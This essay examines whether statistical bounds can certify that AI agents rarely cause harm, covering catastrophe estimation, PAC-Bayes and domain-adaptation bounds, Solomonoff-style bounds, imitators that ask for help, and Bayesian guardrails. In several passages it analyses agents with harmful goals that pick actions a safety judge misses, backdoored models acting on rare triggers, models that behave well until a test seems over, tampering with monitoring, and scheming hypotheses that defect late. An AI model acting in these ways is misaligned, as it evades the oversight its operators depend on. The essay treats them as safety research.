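The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the chance of catastrophe without having to find an example. It proposes to study how a model works and infer how often its parts could combine to produce a catastrophic output.

In one of its illustrations, the detector flags an action only if the action scores too high in 20 specific directions at once. Suppose a researcher finds a different feature inside the model that causes the high score in each direction, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

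This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the features activate independently. If a single cause activates all 20, the probability could be as high as 1 in 100. In a model with a harmful goal, a decision to do harm might activate together all the features needed to carry it out. A method of this kind must therefore detect such coordination, or its estimates will be least accurate for models with harmful goals, which matter most.

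The Alignment Research Center describes a way to do the calculation layer by layer. The method starts with a distribution for the inputs, such as a bell curve, and derives an approximate distribution for the first layer's activations. That distribution becomes the input to the next layer, and so on until the detector's output. A more elaborate version describes each layer by a set of features that switch on independently.

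The Center considers this framework fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how the model computed things. For example, a network's first layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer might compute the same function again and check whether the two answers agree. They always agree, but if the function is too complicated for the researcher's description to capture, the method treats the answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. The method could underestimate the probability of catastrophe in the same way whenever distant parts of a model rely on the same computation and the description doesn't capture it.

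Accurately estimating how often an arbitrary program outputs "yes" is also computationally at least as hard as solving the problems in NP, a large class with no known efficient general method. The Center illustrates this with a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input solves a logic puzzle. In the puzzle, every variable is true or false, and each of *C* clauses rules out one of the eight settings of three variables. If the clauses were independent, a random input would satisfy them all with probability (7/8)^*C*, or about 1.6 in a million for 100 clauses.

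That estimate is sensible for a puzzle chosen at random, but it could be far too low if training selected a puzzle with many solutions. The Center hopes that training must have used some information to make that selection, so an estimator with similar resources could use it too. It proposes to start by treating the model as random, then update the estimate alongside training, using the same information. The aim is to detect deliberate harm, which does not require accurate estimates for every conceivable program.

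This remains a research programme. When the Center described these methods, they had not yet outperformed importance sampling in its experiments. Their estimates are also best guesses and, unlike a PAC-Bayes bound, come with no stated probability of being wrong by more than a given amount.

### An old problem in software engineering

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced the same sample requirement decades ago. For critical flight systems, the target was a failure probability of at most one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. The calculation for a held-out test implies that showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of operation. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would reduce that to 3,400 years.

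Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods could not establish reliability at this level. Littlewood likewise found in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers could scientifically justify only fairly modest claims. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but recognizes that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

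Butler and Finelli considered two ways to reduce the testing. One was reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the history of faults that engineers have found and fixed. They found that these models still required excessive testing. For an AI system, fixing a fault often means retraining, which produces a new model. The old model's clean record then doesn't count as a test of the new one unless the company can show that the two behave almost identically.

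The other was redundancy. Suppose a company has a safety judge check every action its agent proposes. The agent proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 sessions, and the judge misses one harmful action in 1,000. If these failures are independent, harm gets through once in a million sessions, and the company can check each rate with a few thousand suitable examples. Fault-tolerant software makes a similar assumption when it combines separately written versions of a program. Butler and Finelli argued that the reliability of such software was just as infeasible to quantify.

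The assumption is even less secure for an agent with a harmful goal, which might choose actions that the judge can't recognize as harmful. The judge would then miss nearly every harmful action, and harm would get through about once in 1,000 sessions. Testing the judge on ordinary harmful examples wouldn't reveal this. To confirm the one-in-a-million figure by running the agent and the judge together, the company would still need about 3 million clean sessions, the same number it was trying to avoid.

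## When deployment differs from the certified data

Every upper limit so far, on average error and on rare harm, is for inputs from the distribution that supplied the sample, *D*. The proofs work because the empirical risk is an average over independent draws from *D*, so its expected value is the risk over *D*. If the company then uses its agent on inputs from a different distribution, *Q*, the certificate for *D* is still true. But the company needs a limit on the average loss over *Q*, and nothing in the proof connects that loss to the sample.

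Even small changes of setting can matter. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, give the example of a spam filter that works well for one user but badly for another who receives different emails. Research on this problem, known as domain adaptation, has produced several inequalities that extend a guarantee from *D* to *Q*, but each needs extra information about *Q*.

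### How far a certificate stretches

The simplest inequality uses the density ratio, *Q*(*x*)/*D*(*x*), which is how many times more probable an input *x* is in use than in the certified distribution. Let *M* be its largest value, and let *ℓ*(*x*) be the model's average harm loss on input *x*. If the same behaviour on the same input is equally harmful in both settings, then

*R_Q* = Σ *Q*(*x*)*ℓ*(*x*) = Σ *D*(*x*) · [*Q*(*x*)/*D*(*x*)] · *ℓ*(*x*) ≤ *M* Σ *D*(*x*)*ℓ*(*x*) = *M* *R_D*.

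The risk in use is at most *M* times the certified risk. The 80-bit adaptor with 100,000 clean examples had a certified limit of 0.072%. If some inputs are up to a hundred times as common in use, so *M* is 100, the limit rises to 7.2%. No proof can give a lower limit from *M* and the certified risk alone, because the harmful inputs might be exactly the ones that became a hundred times as common.

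If no input more than doubles in frequency, the limit only doubles, from 0.00072 to 0.00144. To keep it at 0.00072 when *M* is 100, the company would have to certify a harm rate of 0.0000072, which takes about a hundred times as many clean examples.

*M* depends on whichever input grew the most, so it can exaggerate the danger. Suppose requests in Portuguese make up 0.01% of the certified distribution and 1% of use, and nothing else changes. *M* is 100 and the limit is again 7.2%. But even if the agent did harm in every Portuguese session, those sessions would add only one percentage point. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, prove a bound that can average the ratio instead. For a single model it becomes

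*R_Q* ≤ *β_q* · *R_D*^(1 − 1/*q*) + *η*.

Here *β_q* is the average of the density ratio's *q*-th power over *D*, raised to the power 1/*q*. As *q* grows, *β_q* approaches *M* and the formula approaches the simpler one. In the Portuguese example with *q* = 2, *β*₂ is 1.41 and the limit is 3.8%.

The last term, *η*, covers inputs that never occur in the certified distribution. Their density ratio is infinite, so no finite multiple of the certified risk limits the harm on them. Germain and colleagues point out that nobody can evaluate the risk on such inputs without further assumptions, but *η* can't exceed their share of use. If the log is down in 1% of real sessions and was never down in certified ones, *η* may be as large as 0.01, however small the certified risk. Using 0.01 amounts to assuming that the agent does harm in every session where the log is down. Under *ask-when-logged*, it does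 harm in those that involve a deletion.

The company also has to know the ratio. It can count how often broad kinds of request occur in each setting, but the mix of prompts within a kind can also differ between settings, and no realistic sample gives the probability of every individual prompt.

### Bounds that add a discrepancy

Shai Ben-David and colleagues took another route, adding a penalty for the difference between the distributions instead of multiplying by a ratio. Their bound is for models that make a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to ask before deleting a file or delete it at once, and the loss is 1 when the choice is wrong. As Germain and colleagues state it, every model *h* in a class *H* satisfies

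*R_Q*(*h*) ≤ *R_D*(*h*) + *d* + *μ*.

The term *d* is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in *H*, between how often the two models disagree under *Q* and how often they disagree under *D*. The other term, *μ*, is the lowest sum of errors on *D* and *Q* that any single model in *H* achieves.

Suppose every file-server session involves a deletion, asking is always the right choice, and the only change in deployment is that the log is down in 1% of sessions. *Always-ask* and *ask-when-logged* never disagree in the certified sessions but disagree in 1% of the deployed ones. No pair of models can have a larger gap between its two disagreement rates, so *d* is 0.01. *Always-ask* makes no errors in either set of sessions, so *μ* is zero. The bound for *ask-when-logged* is therefore 1%, which equals its harm rate in deployment. The bound for *always-ask* is also 1%, because neither *d*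 nor *μ* depends on which model the company has.

The company can estimate *d* without labels, because it can check whether two models disagree without knowing which is right, but it needs labels from both distributions to estimate *μ*. In this example, it knew that *μ* was zero only because it knew the right choice in advance.

The company can easily lack that knowledge. For example, it might certify the agent in an office where the agent should delete temporary files at once, then move it to one where a court has ordered the company to preserve them. The requests look identical, so *d* is zero, but an agent that always handled temporary files correctly in the first office now always gets them wrong. A company that assumed *μ* was negligible would have failed to account for these errors. In fact, *μ* is at least the share of requests that involve temporary files, because any single model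 is wrong about them in one office or the other.

A variant by Mansour and colleagues replaces *μ* with the disagreement between the best model for *D* and the best model for *Q*. It can be tighter, but finding the best model for *Q* also requires labels from *Q*.

A 2013 PAC-Bayes bound by Germain's group replaces the worst pair of models with an average over pairs drawn from the posterior. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) shows how to bound this average difference using unlabelled samples and the KL divergence. But for a certificate on a single model, the average difference is always zero because both models in every pair are the same. The bound's allowance for the change in distribution then depends entirely on a leftover term, which includes how often the model's predictions in use differ from those of the best model for the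 new distribution. If that best model makes no errors, this rate equals the risk the company wanted to bound. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says nobody can control or estimate the leftover term in this family of bounds without labels from the new distribution.

| Quantity | What the company needs to find it |
|---|---|
| Certified risk | Labelled examples from *D* |
| Largest density ratio, *M* | The probabilities of inputs under *D* and *Q*, and an assumption that the same behaviour stays equally harmful |
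| Disagreement between models | Unlabelled inputs |
| Best joint error, *μ* | Labels from both *D* and *Q*, or an assumption |
| Risk on inputs absent from *D* | Labels for those inputs, or a worst-case assumption |

Disagreement can still serve as an alarm. If the company trains many agents and half of them learn *ask-when-logged*, two agents picked at random will disagree in half of the sessions where the log is down. The company could stop the agents and call a person whenever they disagreed. But if all the agents learned *ask-when-logged*, they would all delete files without permission when the log was down, and no disagreement would trigger the alarm.

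### Two models that differ only on a trigger

The log fails from time to time, so somebody might anticipate a failure, but a rarer event would be harder to foresee. Two models could behave identically except on a trigger, a pattern that appears in one training input in a billion, where the clean model does nothing unusual and the other does harm. Researchers have built language models with this kind of conditional behaviour in the laboratory.

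In a million draws from the training distribution, the chance that the trigger never appears is (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 99.9%. If it doesn't appear, both models have the same empirical risk, regardless of the loss function or how carefully people label the outputs.

That leaves the complexity charge. Suppose the harmful model takes 300 more bits to describe. About 30 bits are enough to pick out a one-in-a-billion pattern, so this allows 270 bits for what the model should do on meeting it. Three hundred bits are 208 nats, and spread over a million examples they add about 0.0002 to the charge per example. If the clean model has the 91-bit charge from earlier and neither model does any harm in the sample, the binary-KL form with δ = 0.05 gives these limits:

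| Model | Certified limit on the harm rate | True harm rate in training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.00007 | 0 |
| Harmful on the trigger | 0.00028 | 0.000000001 |

Both certificates are correct. The harmful model causes almost no harm on the certified distribution. If the trigger appears in 1% of deployment inputs, the density ratio is ten million and the harm rate is 1%. Multiplying either certified limit by ten million gives a number far above 1, so neither certificate rules out any harm rate in deployment.

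The company can't use the 300 bits as a warning sign either. It knows the length of the model it has, but not how long the clean version would have been. The adaptors that Zhu and colleagues trained for different tasks varied in length by more than 4,000 bits, so an extra 300 would not stand out. The 300 bits give the clean model enormous prior odds, but those odds change a PAC-Bayes bound only slightly.

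Three billion draws would have a 95% chance of including this particular trigger, but a longer trigger would be much harder to find. Each additional random bit halves the trigger's frequency, so it doubles the number of examples needed to find it, while adding only about one bit to the model's description. A trigger of 128 random bits, a common length for a cryptographic key, would turn up by chance about once in 3 × 10³⁸ draws. With a million examples, specifying it adds only 0.00009 to the bound's per-example complexity term.

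The difficulty can also arise without a planted trigger. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings such as *aabb* that obey two rules: the numbers of *a*'s and *b*'s match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. When given prompts that had already broken the second rule, such as *abaa*, the model still made the counts match 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. An untrained network never did.

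Reizinger and colleagues also trained two more versions with an extra objective on broken prompts, one using helpful examples and the other poisoned ones. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success on the broken prompts varied widely. These prompts have probability zero in the test distribution, so what a model does with them doesn't affect its test loss. They attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias.

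So inductive bias can affect what a model does in unfamiliar conditions, but the three models' PAC-Bayes certificates would differ only because of the models' description lengths.

Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for prompts that are merely very rare. They start with an idealized model that can learn a task from examples in its prompt, then alter its predictions on a few long prompts so that it gets the task wrong. Because each long prompt is extremely improbable, the altered model can be arbitrarily close to the original in KL divergence, and its average loss hardly changes.

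### Certifying again after a change

The 2026 papers that certify language models state this limit explicitly. Zhu and colleagues write that their bounds apply only when the deployment distribution matches the training distribution, unless labelled data from the new domain are available.

With such data, the company can run an ordinary held-out test of its finished model on the new distribution. The complexity charge disappears, and for a reward between 0 and 1 the margin is

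(1 + 1/√*n*) · √(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*),

where *m* is the number of new prompts and *n* is the number of answers per prompt. With 4,096 prompts, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 11 in their original certificate for mathematics. Neither the old certificate nor the model's simplicity contributes anything to the new guarantee.

Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four students on the other three tasks. In nine of the twelve cases, the guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's accuracy. The mathematics student did best, with a guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge 25.9 points above the base model's accuracy. But on database queries, no student from another task had a guaranteed accuracy as high as 13%. Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the original certificates, and finding it required labelled answers from every new task.

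Those labels were easy to get because a program could check the answers, but no program can check in general whether an agent's action is harmful. A company also may not be able to collect examples from conditions that haven't arisen yet. Zhu and colleagues leave out environments that change over time, such as the live online tools that many agents use.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* puts distribution shift outside its scope. If the company updates the model whose outputs a judge checks, or rewrites that model's system prompt, the certificate no longer applies, even though the judge hasn't changed. For a fixed adaptor, recomputing the certificate takes one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution.

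The computing costs little, but the labels may be expensive. Because the judge is already fixed, the company can again leave out the complexity term. To bound the judge's error rate to within one percentage point of its measured rate at δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 labelled examples. At one minute each, that is 250 hours of work after every update. A company that updates weekly and wants 95% confidence that all 52 of a year's certificates hold must divide δ among them, and then needs about 35,000 examples per update.

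### Certifying on a broader distribution

A natural response is to include difficult cases in the certified distribution from the start. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* points out that the i.i.d. condition concerns how certification examples relate to later ones and does not restrict their content, so the distribution may include adversarial prompts and conversations of many turns. Egida, one of the paper's four data sets, consists of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick safety-trained models into giving harmful answers.

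This helps when the company can list the conditions it is worried about. Suppose the certified distribution is a mixture of several kinds of input, and deployment changes only their proportions. If the rarest kind makes up a share *w* of the mixture, no density ratio can exceed 1/*w*. With jailbreaks as 10% of the mixture, a certified limit of 0.00072 becomes at most 0.0072 for a day on which every request is a jailbreak from the same source. The limit loosens as the mixture covers more kinds of input. With a hundred equally common kinds, it rises to 0.072 for a day devoted to any one of them.

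The file-server company could easily protect itself against *ask-when-logged* by running 10% of its certification sessions with the log switched off and comparing the disks before and after to find unauthorized deletions. An agent following *ask-when-logged* would fail in about 10,000 of 100,000 sessions, but someone must first realize that the agent's behavior might depend on the log.

Attackers make the listing harder, because the proportions within a kind change too. They will look for a jailbreak that works and use it repeatedly instead of drawing at random from Egida, and its density ratio may be enormous or infinite. The paraphrase that Angell and colleagues gave to Phi-4 showed that an ordinary change of wording can be enough. An attacker who adapts to the agent's replies doesn't draw from any fixed distribution, and the bounds that don't need the i.i.d. assumption limit a different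 quantity, the total error over a sequence.

Making the distribution as broad as possible doesn't solve this. A company could certify its model on uniformly random strings of 20 tokens, so that every prompt of that length could appear. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ such strings. If an attacker always sends the same one, the density ratio is therefore about 10⁹⁴, and no sample the company could collect would make the certified risk small enough to give a useful bound after multiplying by that ratio.

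The worst case for a broad test is a model that misbehaves when it sees a sign that the test is over. The company can add jailbreaks, broken logs and simulated emergencies, but if all of them contain some clue that they are simulations, the certified distribution still doesn't include real use. The company could remove the clue by sampling from real use, with the agent's actions taking effect as usual. Any harm in that sample would then be real, so this works only for harms that the company can tolerate while it counts them.

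## Bounds on total error for any sequence of inputs

Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction bounds the total error that an ideal Bayesian predictor makes over a whole sequence of inputs, without assuming a distribution over those inputs. They can come from any source in any order, and they can change without warning. The bound depends on how much weight the prior gives to the process that really generates the data, so the prior becomes an assumption. A PAC-Bayes bound, by contrast, holds for any prior fixed in advance.

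### Solomonoff's bound

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) states the bound for a predictor that receives inputs one at a time. For each input, the predictor assigns a probability to each of two possible labels and then receives the correct one. In the file-server example, each input could be a session with a request to delete a file, and the label whether a human administrator asks the owner first.

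The predictor starts with equal weight on every program of a fixed length. Short programs get more total weight because they can be padded with useless bits in many ways. If the length is 100 bits, a program that needs only 30 has about 2^70 versions among the 2^100 strings, so its total weight is about 2^−30. After each label, the predictor updates the weights by Bayes' rule and uses them to average the programs' predictions for the next input.

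Its loss on an input is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual label. This is 0 if it was certain and right, 1 bit if it gave the right label a probability of one half, and 20 bits if it gave it one in a million. If the true process is *μ*, and the shortest program for *μ* has *C*(*μ*) bits, then for any sequence of inputs

expected total loss ≤ *C*(*μ*) + total entropy of *μ*.

The entropy is the expected loss of a predictor even when it uses *μ* itself. It would be 1 bit per session if the administrator tossed a coin in every session, and it is zero if she follows a fixed rule.

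The proof is short. The total loss is −log₂ of the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the actual labels. For a Bayesian predictor, this product equals the probability that the original mixture of programs gave to the whole sequence of labels. The mixture is a weighted sum in which *μ* has a weight of at least 2^−*C*(*μ*) and no term is negative, so

mixture's probability of the labels ≥ 2^−*C*(*μ*) × *μ*'s probability of the labels.

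Taking −log₂ of both sides shows that the predictor's log loss is at most *C*(*μ*) bits more than that of *μ*. Averaging over labels drawn from *μ* gives the bound. No step depends on where the inputs came from.

Suppose *always-ask* and *ask-when-logged* are the only rules, with the earlier prior weights of 2^−30 and 2^−50. Logged sessions leave the odds between them unchanged. If the log then fails and the administrator always asks, the predictor loses almost nothing. If she asks only when logged, the predictor loses 20 bits in that session, drops *always-ask*, and predicts correctly from then on. The total loss stays below the limit of 50 bits in both cases, because the limit holds for any sequence of inputs, including one where the log fails.

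This bound is hard to apply because nobody knows *C*(*μ*), the description length of the truth. A compression bound avoids this problem by using the description length of a trained model, which is a file of known size.

No computer can run the ideal predictor either, so Bushnaq also considers a version that limits each program's running time and memory. These limits may exclude *μ*, but the bound holds with any program that fits within them. That program's length replaces *C*(*μ*), and its total loss replaces the entropy. If the best such program's loss exceeds the entropy by 0.001 bits per input, the excess adds 10,000 bits to the bound over ten million inputs and keeps growing with more inputs.

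### The same bound for neural networks

For a neural network, Bushnaq replaces the count of programs with a volume of weights. The predictor starts with equal belief in every setting of the weights inside a large box, updates by Bayes' rule, and averages the predictions of all the settings. For any setting *w** in the box, any tolerance ε ≥ 0 and any *N* inputs,

expected total loss ≤ *C*(*w**, ε) + *N*ε + expected total loss of *w**.

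*C*(*w**, ε) is −log₂ of the fraction of the box's volume that behaves like *w**. A point in the box behaves like *w** if it gives every label a log-probability within ε bits of the one *w** gives. If a millionth of the volume does, *C*(*w**, ε) is about 20 bits. The proof is the same as before, with this region of the box in place of the programs for *μ*.

The bound includes a tolerance ε because weights are real numbers, and specifying one exactly could take infinitely many bits. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million inputs and that each halving of ε adds 1,000 bits to *C*(*w**, ε). Reducing ε from 0.004 to 0.002 then lowers the tolerance term by 2,000 bits, so the bound falls by 1,000 bits overall. Reducing it from 0.002 to 0.001 lowers the tolerance term by only 1,000 bits, which leaves the bound unchanged, and further halving makes the bound worse.

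Bushnaq's definition requires agreement on every possible input. Singular learning theory, the existing theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks, uses a similar volume but requires agreement only on average over the training distribution. If every training session was logged, two networks that differ only when the log is down would agree perfectly by that average but not under Bushnaq's definition. The stricter requirement means the bound still holds when the inputs change, but it also makes the region smaller and the bound larger. Bushnaq leaves open how much larger it is in practice.

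Analysts can leave out inputs that they are sure will never occur. Bushnaq's example is an image classifier that will never receive pictures above a certain brightness. But this brings back some of the problem from the last section, since the analysts have to know which inputs won't occur in deployment.

Nobody has measured this quantity for a large network. If fixing each weight to within one part in 256 of its range were enough to guarantee agreement, it would be at most 32 billion bits for a network with four billion weights. The true figure could be far lower, because many combinations of weights may produce the same behaviour.

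A rule with a short program might also take up very little of a network's parameter space. Bushnaq conjectures that a predictor built from programs can do nearly as well as one built from a network, apart from a term for the length of the network's description. He thinks the converse is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since families of polynomials also fit his definition of a network. It might hold for transformers that write out their reasoning, which can simulate a computer with limited memory, but he could not prove it. One obstacle was stopping the unused weights from interfering with the simulated program. Without such a proof, a short program for the true rule doesn't imply a small error bound for the network.

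### What a million bits allows

Suppose the truth is a fixed rule that takes a million bits (about 125 kilobytes) to describe. Each time the predictor gives the right answer a probability of one half or less, it loses at least one bit, so this can happen at most a million times. It can give the right answer a probability of one in a million or less at most about 50,000 times.

A million errors over a billion predictions is a rate of 0.1%, and the rate falls towards zero as the predictions continue. If each error costs the company at most $50, the total cost is at most $50 million, however the inputs change. This guarantee is useful in the low-stakes setting of Buhl and colleagues, where no single action can do great damage.

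But the bound doesn't restrict when the errors come. A predictor could use up very little of its million bits over ten years and then be confidently wrong about the first decision that could cause a catastrophe. Its long record doesn't rule this out, because the rules that would fail at that decision may have predicted everything correctly until then. Errors of the same probability also count equally, whether they concern a temporary file or the only copy of the payroll.

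### An imitator that asks for help

One way to deal with the timing is to have the system stop and ask whenever plausible hypotheses disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents an agent that learns to act like a human demonstrator. Its theory covers environments that never restart, whereas earlier theory assumed a restart after each attempt.

The agent has a list of possible models of the demonstrator, with a prior weight for each, and it updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it ranks the models by weight and shortlists every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The agent then takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the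 agent asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one serious model gives actions A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives 0.5 to each. The agent takes A with probability 0.5, takes B with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2.

This handles the failed log well. Suppose the file-server agent imitates the administrator, and both *always-ask* and *ask-when-logged* are among its serious models. While the log is running, both models predict that she will ask the owner, so the agent asks the owner without consulting her. When the log fails, *always-ask* gives deleting without permission a probability of zero, and *ask-when-logged* gives asking a probability of zero. The minimum across the models is then zero for both actions, so the agent hands the decision to the administrator. This works even if nobody foresaw that the log would fail, as long as one of the serious models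 correctly predicts what she would do when it does.

The guarantee depends on the true model staying on the serious list. Its current weight is its prior weight multiplied by the ratio of two probabilities for the observed data, the one it gives and the one the whole mixture gives. Since the data come from the true model, the inverse of this ratio cannot grow on average. By a version of Markov's inequality, the chance that the true model's weight ever falls below δ times its prior weight is therefore at most δ. All the weights together sum to 1, so a model whose weight is above α always qualifies as serious. If the true model has a prior weight *w*, the chance that it ever leaves the list is at most

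α/*w*.

With *w* = 2^−30 and α a hundred times smaller, this is 1%. As long as the true model is on the list, the agent never takes an action that the demonstrator would certainly not take, because the minimum for that action is zero. So if the administrator never deletes without permission, the agent has at least a 99% chance of never doing so, on any sequence of inputs.

Actions that the demonstrator sometimes takes are harder to control. Suppose she chooses A or B with equal probability, and a rival serious model gives A probability 1. The agent takes A with probability 0.5 and otherwise asks her. She answers A half the time, so the total probability of A is 0.75. In general, an agent that asks with probability θ can make an action as much as 1 + θ times as likely as it is under the demonstrator. These factors can multiply over many steps, so the agent resembles her only if it eventually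 stops asking.

Cohen and colleagues prove that it does. If there are |*A*| possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over the agent's whole life is at most

|*A*| α^−3 (24/*w* + 12).

For two actions and the same *w* and α, this is about 6 × 10⁴³. An agent that asked at every step would add 1 to the sum each time, so the theorem allows it to ask at each of its first 6 × 10⁴³ steps. By a further theorem, events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the agent. With these numbers, it gives a limit below 1 only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below about e^(−4 × 10¹⁴), even for a single step. Both results are useless as numerical limits, but they show that such an agent is possible in principle.

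In a small simulation, the agent asked for help far less often than the formula allows. It imitated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the pattern of recommendations becomes clearly wrong. It had about half a million possible models of the travel agent. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, or roughly one recommendation in 25, and no client left. The formula would allow it to ask more than 10⁵⁰ times.

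Cohen and colleagues list two main weaknesses. First, the true demonstrator must be among the models (realizability). They expect this assumption to fail in many practical settings because no computational model matches a person exactly. Second, the designer must set α well below *w* without knowing *w*, and Cohen and colleagues have no general advice on estimating *w*. A cautious designer would choose a tiny α, but then the serious list includes more strange models and the agent asks more often.

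### A guardrail that uses the most alarming theory

Asking for help requires someone who knows the right action. A guardrail can instead block any action that looks too risky. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes ordinary safety tests as spot checks, which a system may recognize and behave well for. He instead proposes evaluating each action just before the system takes it.

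Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the right member sees. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is at least the true probability, so it is a safe upper bound. Some theories are more plausible than others, so the paper's guardrail considers only those with enough posterior weight.

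Their main result for data that need not be i.i.d. uses the same serious list as the imitator, with theories of the world in place of models of a demonstrator. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every moment and for every proposed action,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any serious theory.

This answers the problem of timing directly, because the inequality holds for the first dangerous action as well as for the millionth.

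In an invented example, the file-server agent proposes to delete an old folder. Under one theory, the folder is an unused cache. Under another it is an outdated backup, and under a third it is the only copy of the payroll.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Disused cache | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Stale backup | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Only copy of the payroll | 0.01 | 0.6 |

Averaging over the theories gives a 0.9% chance of harm. With α = 0.05, the payroll theory is not serious, so the guardrail reports 2%. With α = 0.005, it is serious, so the guardrail reports 60%. If the company allows any action with a reported risk below 5%, the choice of α determines whether the agent deletes the folder.

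Bengio and colleagues prove a version without α for i.i.d. data. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the upper limit. Here it picks the payroll theory (0.006, compared with 0.0018 and 0.0009), so the limit is 60%. A limit chosen this way is valid once there are enough data, but the proposition doesn't specify how much is enough, so on its own it can't justify a numerical limit at any particular moment.

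The test game for the guardrails has ten possible actions and lasts up to 25 turns. Each action gives a random reward that depends on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values, and a reward above a threshold ends the game in an explosion. There are 1,024 possible lists, few enough for exact Bayesian calculations. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an action, and explosions were common. Intermediate values of α did about as well as averaging over the theories.

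The theorem covers only part of this range. Each list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so 99% confidence requires α below about one in 100,000. At α = 1/1,024 or more, the guaranteed confidence is zero or less, so an agent can perform well but the theorem doesn't guarantee its safety. For actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, guardrails with a large α usually underestimated that probability.

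The experiment also shows how risk accumulates even with perfect knowledge. One guardrail used the true theory, which would be unavailable in practice, and with a threshold of 0.1 it still often let the agent blow up. Twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. Meeting the earlier target of at most a 1% chance of any harm in a million decisions would require each action's risk to be below about one in 100 million under every serious theory.

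Such a test may reject most useful actions. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, and they leave open how to limit the loss from this over-caution. One suggestion is to have a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. This would help where the mentor's actions contradict those theories, but it would take more human time.

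The construction can help when an agent might tamper with its own monitoring. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the log records harm. The data can't separate them while the log works, but if α is small enough, both are likely to stay on the serious list until the first failure. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first tampering attempt, before any data distinguish the two theories.

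### Realizability and deceptive hypotheses

Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presents the imitation result as a response to the problem of harmful learned goals. The worry is that a Bayesian predictor will give weight to hypotheses that contain a scheming agent. The agent predicts well for a long time so that its hypothesis keeps its weight, then makes a false prediction when the damage would be greatest. Cohen's construction requests help whenever such a hypothesis disagrees with the others.

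Commenters on the post discussed how often that would happen. One gave a difficult case with *N* hypotheses about the demonstrator and *N* decisions, any of which might be catastrophic. On one unknown decision, every false hypothesis favors the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis counts against the right action. All the decisions look alike to the agent, so it has to ask about every one. The number of questions can therefore grow as 1/*w*, while the total loss in Solomonoff's bound grows only as log₂(1/*w*).

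The commenter put the prior weight of a correct model of a human below 2^(−10¹⁴). At that weight, even Solomonoff's bound allows 10¹⁴ errors. A service that answered 1.2 billion requests a week could get every one wrong for about 1,600 years without exceeding that bound. A number of questions that grows as 1/*w* would be far larger, on the order of 2^(10¹⁴) or more.

Cohen agreed that the dependence can't be better than 1/*w* in the worst case, and said the bound he had proved was worse. But he thought the worst case unrealistic. He argued that most false hypotheses are bad at prediction, and that the first paragraph of text the agent reads would eliminate at least half of those that start with more weight than the truth. As long as each observation keeps halving the competing hypotheses, the truth gains weight exponentially. Once only hypotheses that can predict correctly survive, the truth's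 weight depends on how it compares with the deceptive ones, and no longer on its tiny starting weight. He also expected many deceptive hypotheses to choose the same favourable moments, so that one question would eliminate many of them.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, sketched a procedure that makes this dependence explicit for a demonstrator who follows a fixed rule with two possible actions. Let *v* be an upper limit on the total prior weight of the malign hypotheses and *w* a lower limit on the weight of the truth. The predictor discards every hypothesis with weight below *w*. At each decision, it adds up the weight of the hypotheses that predict each action. If one action's total exceeds the other's by more than *v*, the malign hypotheses can't account for the difference, so the predictor takes that action. It also acts if all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise, it queries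 the demonstrator.

While the total remaining weight is much larger than *v*, the predictor asks only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. Later, each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least *w*. The number of questions is therefore roughly

log₂(1/*v*) + *v*/*w*.

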